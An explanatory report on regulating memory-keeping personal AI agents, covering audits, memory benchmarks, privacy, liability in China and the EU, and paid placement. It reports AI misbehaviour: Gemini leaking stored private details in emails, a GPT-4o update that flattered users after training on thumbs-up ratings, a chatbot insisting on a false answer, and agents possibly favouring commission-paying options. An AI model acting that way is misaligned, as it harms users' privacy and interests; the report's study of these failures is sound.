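If a company knows which accounts belong to an auditor, it could treat them more carefully, so auditors should keep some accounts secret. They should also study conversations donated by real users, because tests with invented users may miss problems that develop over years.

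Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. Solarova and colleagues warn that auditors who depend financially on platforms may become biased. They name rotating audit firms and state-funded auditors as neglected alternatives. For agents, even ordinary outside testing is rare. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party tests for only three of the 30 agents.

### What memory benchmarks leave out

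Auditors might use existing benchmarks, the standard tests researchers run to compare systems. Most of these measure whether an agent can remember something or use it in a task. Ding and colleagues checked 12 representative benchmarks against six situations that an agent with lasting memory would face. The table shows how many times they gave each rating.

| Situation | Fully tested | Partly tested | Not tested |
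|---|---|---|---|
| Memory shared among several users | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Outdated information | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Social relationships and changing beliefs | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Real actions with side effects | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Limits set by privacy or consent | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Recovery from a wrong entry | 0 | 0 | 12 |

An agent could therefore score highly on any of these benchmarks by remembering the man's diagnosis, even if he never agreed to that or had asked the company to delete it.

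The survey also describes a few benchmarks beyond these 12 that cover some of the gaps. CIMemories tests whether assistants keep information in the context where it belongs. MEME tests whether a change or deletion carries over to other entries that depend on it. The systems it tested scored only 3% on one type of task and 1% on another, so good recall doesn't guarantee good deletion.

The wider research has the same imbalance. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving information, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback (returning to an earlier state after an error). None reports how often recovery succeeds after bad information has entered memory, or what resources it takes. Ding and colleagues warn that their collection isn't exhaustive, but they searched especially hard for work on governance, so their search is unlikely to have exaggerated the gap.

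Ding and colleagues propose a test that follows an agent through a series of events instead of only grading its answers. For an AI travel agent, an auditor could save a false diagnosis in its memory, let it book a hotel, correct the diagnosis, withdraw permission to use health data and restart the agent. The auditor would then check whether the false entry was still retrievable, whether the agent respected the withdrawn permission, and whether the company could identify the affected booking. Fixed rules can decide most of these checks, so the auditor wouldn't have to trust another AI model's judgment for them. So far, the researchers have built only a pilot version.

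### The privacy cost of checking

Auditing an agent could intrude on privacy more than auditing a feed, because it could expose conversations about a divorce, a debt or an illness rather than just what someone watched. Testing with invented users avoids much of this problem, which is another reason to start with them. Donated conversations require more care because they can include information about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Auditors could run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only aggregate figures, such as the share of deleted details that agents later used.

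Retrieval logs create a risk even without an audit. If a log contains the words "ulcerative colitis", a copy of the diagnosis remains there after the user deletes it from the agent's memory. Ding and colleagues point out that an unalterable log conflicts directly with a right to erasure. The log could instead record a reference number that points to nothing once the user deletes the memory entry. Someone might still guess the subject from the time and task, so the company should also delete old logs.

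A registry of individual agents could also become a record of people's activities. To reduce this risk, Hadfield and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. This protection depends on courts and an independent data holder. In China, where the authorities can already demand providers' data, detailed logs of agents' memory could help the state monitor what people tell their agents.

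### Small and open-source developers

A three-person start-up may not be able to afford the thousands of test sessions that a large company can. In China, even filing can be an obstacle. The law firm Reed Smith says regulators are likely to treat an agent offered to customers or vendors as a public service, so the company must meet the dual filing requirement. In practice, only companies with a local presence can apply.

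Open-source developers may not know who uses their agent or have access to any user's memory, so they may be unable to report failed deletions or open accounts for an auditor. It would be fairer to put these duties on whoever runs the agent as a service for others. The developer could describe how the memory system works, and people who run the agent only for themselves wouldn't have to file anything.

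But a blanket exemption for open source would go too far. For seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, the developers had published the code of the framework around the model. Those developers included Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and ByteDance.

Size alone is also a poor guide to risk. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users would exclude a counseling agent with 20,000 users, even though the agent might hold more sensitive information than a popular shopping assistant. Regulators could require the five-question filing from every commercial service with memory, standard tests from those that save sensitive data, and full yearly audits only from the largest. Too many duties for each agent could lead companies to drop useful features, which may partly be why ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew their custom agents.

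Shared tests would reduce the cost. Jarin and colleagues plan to share their software and data with researchers. A regulator could maintain a similar set for small companies and keep some questions secret so that nobody could prepare an agent for them. China's guidelines also encourage mutual recognition of test results. If 200 start-ups use the same memory system, one thorough test of that system could cover all of them. Each start-up would still need a shorter test of its own product, because the memory system might delete a diagnosis correctly while the start-up's chat history keeps a copy.

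## What do recommender rules leave out when an agent acts for its user?

Even perfect filings and audits would leave some problems with personal agents unsolved. Recommender rules mostly concern what a company shows its user, and a feed leaves the user to choose from what it suggests. An agent may reserve a table, pay a deposit and tell the restaurant about the user's diet before the user has seen the choice. The rules help much less when an agent reveals private information or spends money badly.

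### What Gemini put in its emails

The FORGETMENOT audit included a small test of whether an agent would reveal stored details in an email to someone else. Jarin and colleagues ran it only on Gemini, because the other four agents didn't send emails on their own.

With all of Gemini's memory on, the researchers gave it details about invented users by pasting in text rather than through ordinary chats. Gemini agreed to save about 82% of those details. The researchers then prompted it to send emails and read the ones that arrived. They counted a detail as a leak only if it appeared in an email but nowhere in the current session, which meant it had come from memory.

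Gemini leaked the detail in question 31.9% of the time, and it leaked 59 of the 83 details at least once. Those 59 included a home address, a student's immigration status, emergency treatment after a miscarriage, blackouts from drinking, and a mother's maiden name, which some companies still use as a security question. Gemini leaked identifiers such as ID numbers much less often, 10% of the time.

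Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of its responses to the audit's indirect prompts, more often than any other agent. A refusal in chat is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it writes to someone other than its user.

The researchers call the email test a proof of concept, and its 31.9% result is not an estimate of how often Gemini leaks secrets in normal use. The test was as small as the rest of the audit, and it assumed hostile or accidental prompts. An attacker might hide a hostile prompt in an email or web page that the agent reads. The test also doesn't show that the other agents are safer, because they leaked nothing only by not sending emails, and they will lose that protection once they can send them.

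The recommender rules help little here. Turning personalization off would prevent the leak if the switch worked, but the man with ulcerative colitis would also lose his seat near the toilet. Article 27 of the DSA covers how a system chooses what to show its user, not what it tells other people. The GDPR is more useful because it limits companies to the data they need for a purpose, and an agent rarely needs to mention a miscarriage in an email. But a regulator can enforce that limit only after the email is sent. The agent could prevent the harm by showing the user each message and its recipient before sending it, provided the user keeps reading them.

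### Learning what to tell whom

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, argue that asking for broad consent in advance works badly for agents, because nobody can predict every disclosure. They want the agent to learn which disclosures its user would accept. It would describe each one by whose information it is, what kind it is, who sends and receives it, and on what terms. The man might let an airline know about his disease but not a colleague.

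The agent would then choose the action with the highest expected value:

a* = arg max E[R(C, a)]

Here C is the context, a is a possible action, and R is how much the user would value that action in that context. R is uncertain, so the agent averages over its best guesses. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance that the man would welcome an email to his hotel, with a value of 1, and a 10% chance that he would hate it, with a value of −20. The expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so sending nothing, which has a value of 0, is better. If he then says he doesn't mind hotels knowing, the first probability might rise to 99%. The expected value would then be 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, and the agent would send the email.

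Unlike a rule that follows the user's most likely preference, this approach takes rare but serious mistakes into account. But Zhang and colleagues haven't tested it, and it is unclear where an agent would get a number like −20. They would also let the agent learn from implicit signals, such as a user rephrasing a request to be less specific. Systems can easily misread such signals, as has already happened with feeds. A record of what someone wants to hide, and from whom, would also be very sensitive.

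### Ads and paid placement

Ads beside an assistant's answers are the easier commercial problem, because a label lets users recognize an ad and ignore it. When OpenAI announced its first ad tests in January 2026, it promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to personalize ads since 16 December 2025 in most countries, though not initially in the EU or the UK. A label may not tell users which conversation led to such an ad.

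Paid placement inside the answer is harder to deal with. Liu and colleagues expect merchants to offer tools that assistants can use directly, so one conversation can cover comparing, choosing and buying. Merchants could then bid for a place in that conversation. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September 2025, when it introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee on each sale. It said it did not favor products with the checkout, but when several merchants sold the same product, having the checkout was one factor in their ranking.

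Liu and colleagues think people will accept commercial content only if they can recognize that it's sponsored and it doesn't override their instructions. Users also need to know whether a merchant merely qualifies for a recommendation or has paid for preference. OpenAI's checkout made this harder to tell, because a merchant that paid the fee could rank higher among sellers of the same product.

### Is a label enough?

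Suppose the travel start-up's agent finds two suitable hotels. One costs €120 a night and pays a 5% commission, and the other costs €130 and pays 15%. The start-up earns €6 a night from the cheaper room and €19.50 from the other. If the agent lists both and labels the sponsored one, the man has a fair chance of picking the cheaper room. If he has told it to book something suitable, he may never see a list, so a label may not help him.

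Ranking disclosure has a similar weakness. The start-up could truthfully name commissions as a main parameter and keep booking the €130 room. EU consumer law already requires companies to disclose payments for a higher position in search results, but this too helps only if someone looks at the results.

A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own while carrying out the task, much as the law expects of a lawyer or trustee. The agent could still choose the €130 room because it was quieter, but not because it paid the company a higher commission. An auditor could swap the two rooms' commissions and repeat the request many times. If the agent's bookings switched to whichever room paid the higher commission, the company would have broken its duty.

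Most real choices are harder to judge than this, because hotels differ in many ways and a company can nearly always find some advantage in the one that pays it the most. A strict duty might also lead companies that live on commissions to charge their users or close. It may be better to start with a narrower rule that payments must not influence the agent's choice when it doesn't show the user the alternatives. Companies could still sell labeled ads and labeled places in a list. Neither the 2022 Provisions nor the DSA contains such a rule.

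### Approval instead of viewing time

A company that sells no ads still wants people to like its agent and come back. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time and rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer. Experience with assistants suggests that explicit signals can mislead too.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this addition had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up is one of the most explicit forms of feedback, but people also give it to answers that merely please them.

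Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not be the only cause of the problem. Still, the usual measures looked fine while the product got worse, as with the sleep reminder that kept people up later.

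*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less. Participants chose how much to use it, so the pattern may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The study therefore doesn't show that an agent tuned for continued use would make people lonely, but it is a good reason not to treat long conversations as proof of success.

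Memory complicates acting for a user because an agent can learn what pleases that person. Liu and colleagues ask whether an agent should serve what attracts people in the moment, what they explicitly ask for, what it infers is good for them, or what they committed to earlier. Suppose a man asks his agent in January to help him save for an apartment, and in July asks it to book a five-star hotel. Booking the hotel at once will probably earn the agent a better rating than mentioning the apartment. A regulator has no good way to decide which he really wants, but the company that runs the agent could let him say in advance when he wants to be reminded of his savings goal.

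China's duty to publish an algorithm's purposes is the recommender rule that comes closest to addressing this problem. A useful version for agents would require companies to disclose what they reward in training and product tests, such as ratings, longer conversations or daily return visits. The EU could also require this in the DSA's risk assessments, which so far cover only a few assistants.

When an agent acts for a user, the company can measure something better than a rating at the end of a chat. It could check a month later whether the user kept the booking, asked for a refund or would make the same choice again. This information takes longer to collect, and users may not bother to provide it, but flattering them is less likely to improve the results.

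### Who pays when an agent causes harm

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued guidance on harm from AI on 7 September 2026. The guidance, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), has 24 articles on disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that this policy document guides courts in applying existing laws and creates no new ones. The AI itself bears no responsibility, so a claim has to be against a developer, provider or user.

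Under Article 3, a company is liable only if it was at fault, unless another law sets a stricter rule. In judging fault, courts should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, the risks, and what the company did or could have done to prevent harm. They should also consider how well the user could foresee and control the harm. If an agent booked a nonrefundable room without asking, its autonomy and the lack of an approval screen would probably count against the company, though it would probably help the company if the man had turned off such a screen himself.

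According to Zhao, the court chose this approach because heavy liability could discourage innovation while AI is at an early stage. *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an article from the court system's newspaper, reports a different emphasis at a meeting of the court's adjudication committee about the draft, where one view was that judges should restrain AI companies' urge for profit and get them to take more responsibility for safety.

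The guidance treats AI in physical products differently. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, explains in *规则转译* (2026) that a self-driving car falls under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. Sun justifies lighter treatment for generative AI by pointing out that it mainly produces information and doesn't directly cause physical harm. This reasoning fits a personal agent less well because, although the agent has no body, it can empty a bank account without anyone reading its output first.

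A Hangzhou case shows how one court treated an ordinary chatbot. In June 2025, a user asked the chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot insisted it was right, said it would pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost. The Chinese site Huxiu reports that the court held that an AI has no legal status of its own, so it could not make a binding promise. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the court added that the user could not reasonably treat the output as the company's commitment. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that the court also declined to treat generative AI as a product, so strict liability did not apply.

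This result seems sensible for a chatbot's exaggerated claim, but it settles little about agents. A hotel that receives a booking and a card payment has much better reason to rely on them than a user has to rely on such a claim. If the man gave the agent his card and permission to book, he may well have to pay the hotel and then try to recover the money from the start-up.

The burden of proof depends on the kind of harm:

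| What the agent does | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the man's diagnosis to a stranger | Under PIPL Art. 69, the company must prove that it was not at fault | Under GDPR Art. 82, the company must pay for harm from a breach unless it proves that it was not responsible |
| Books a nonrefundable room he didn't want | He generally has to prove fault or a breach of contract | Mostly depends on national law |
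| Writes something false about his manager | The company is liable if it doesn't act promptly after the manager notifies it | Mostly depends on national law |

The rule on false statements, Article 7 of the Chinese guidance, works for a chatbot that keeps repeating a lie, because the company can stop it, but doesn't help much with a single email, which does its damage before the manager can complain. The guidance also makes a business liable for the damage if it uses algorithms to set unreasonably different prices, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), the court newspaper's summary. A customer could therefore sue without waiting for the CAC, but would still have to find out what others had paid.

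The main obstacle to a claim over an unwanted booking is evidence, because the man has to prove fault but the start-up holds the logs. Zhao explains that Chinese courts may require a developer that denies copyright infringement to produce its training records. A similar rule for agents' action logs would make claims like the man's much more realistic to pursue.

The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so an injured person needn't prove fault. But it covers only personal injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, which seem to be the harms a personal agent is most likely to cause.

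### An agent that holds the user's profile

Acting for a user can also be an advantage. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* that a person's own agent could hold that person's profile and make the final selection from the videos and products that several platforms supply.

One argument is that only the user can bring all the data together. Competing platforms have little reason to share it, and the EU's Digital Markets Act restricts the largest companies' ability to combine data across their own services without consent. No platform's records show whether someone searched for a laptop for work or as a gift. The user can download records from each service, give them to an agent and explain them in plain language.

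Fifteen people took part in the test, using agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In one task, the agent saw up to a year of a person's activity, then ranked a list that mixed products the person bought in the next three months with 40 others. In another, it suggested 20 YouTube videos, half like the person's past viewing and half aimed at new interests. Participants rated the videos without knowing which data the agent had used.

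| Result | Data from one platform | Data from several platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: at least one real purchase in the top five | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| YouTube: videos the person would watch | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| Videos like past viewing | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| Videos aimed at new interests | 45.3% | 58.3% |

The largest gain was for new interests, equal to about one more good suggestion in every ten. That is promising, because feeds learn mostly about things they have already shown. But both columns come from the same kind of agent, and the experiment didn't compare it with Amazon's or YouTube's own recommender, which can learn from millions of other customers. The agent also had more data in the second condition, and Wang and colleagues accept that future tests need to separate the effect of having more data from the effect of combining data across platforms.

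If the idea works at scale, it could make the non-profiled option much more attractive. Someone could switch off YouTube's profiling and let their own agent pick from popular or recent videos. A rule such as "no sports betting" could apply in every app, and it would still hold after the user spent a few evenings watching betting videos. Liu and colleagues call this a "user-controlled intent layer", which records temporary goals, exclusions and permissions as well as lasting tastes.

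### Dependence on the agent's provider

The danger is that one AI company would then see more of a person's life than any platform does now. Wang and colleagues reply that this is temporary, because models will increasingly run on people's devices. For larger jobs, they propose secure hardware designed to stop even the server's operator from reading the data. They also point out that users can change providers.

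Even in the paper's own experiment, users were still far from holding their own profiles. Participants kept their raw files at home and removed identifying details before the agent processed them, but the agent used Claude models, which run on remote servers. Years of searches can identify someone even without a name. A provider that holds the whole profile is also as tempted as a platform to sell ads or favor its partners, so a user-held profile needs a loyalty rule at least as much as a platform-held one.

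Being able to switch providers protects users only if they can take the agent's memory with them. Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive their data in a machine-readable format and transfer it elsewhere. But it applies only when the company relies on consent or a contract, whereas the right to object in Article 21 applies mainly when the company relies on legitimate interests. So a user can usually move an agent's memory or object to its use, but not both. EU data-protection authorities also interpret Article 20 as excluding data a company has inferred, which could leave out much of what makes an agent useful.

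Users could instead ask the old agent to list what it remembers and paste the list into the new one, but the FORGETMENOT results suggest the list would leave out a lot. Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Claude after ordinary chats, with only saved memories left. When asked generally what it remembered, ChatGPT revealed 31% of the invented users' details, less than half of what it revealed when asked about each one. Claude revealed 6%, about a quarter of what it revealed when asked specific questions. The old provider would also keep its copy until the user deleted it.

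The format of a user's profile also matters. Liu and colleagues explain that plain language is easy to read but hard for software to apply consistently, while embeddings are easier for software to apply but hard to read. They suggest labelling each entry in a structured form with its source, its date, how certain it is and what it may influence. They also want users to be able to share only part of a profile, limit what it is used for and withdraw access later. With such labels, a new agent could see that "prefers aisle seats" was a guess from one trip to Lisbon, and ask the user whether it was right.
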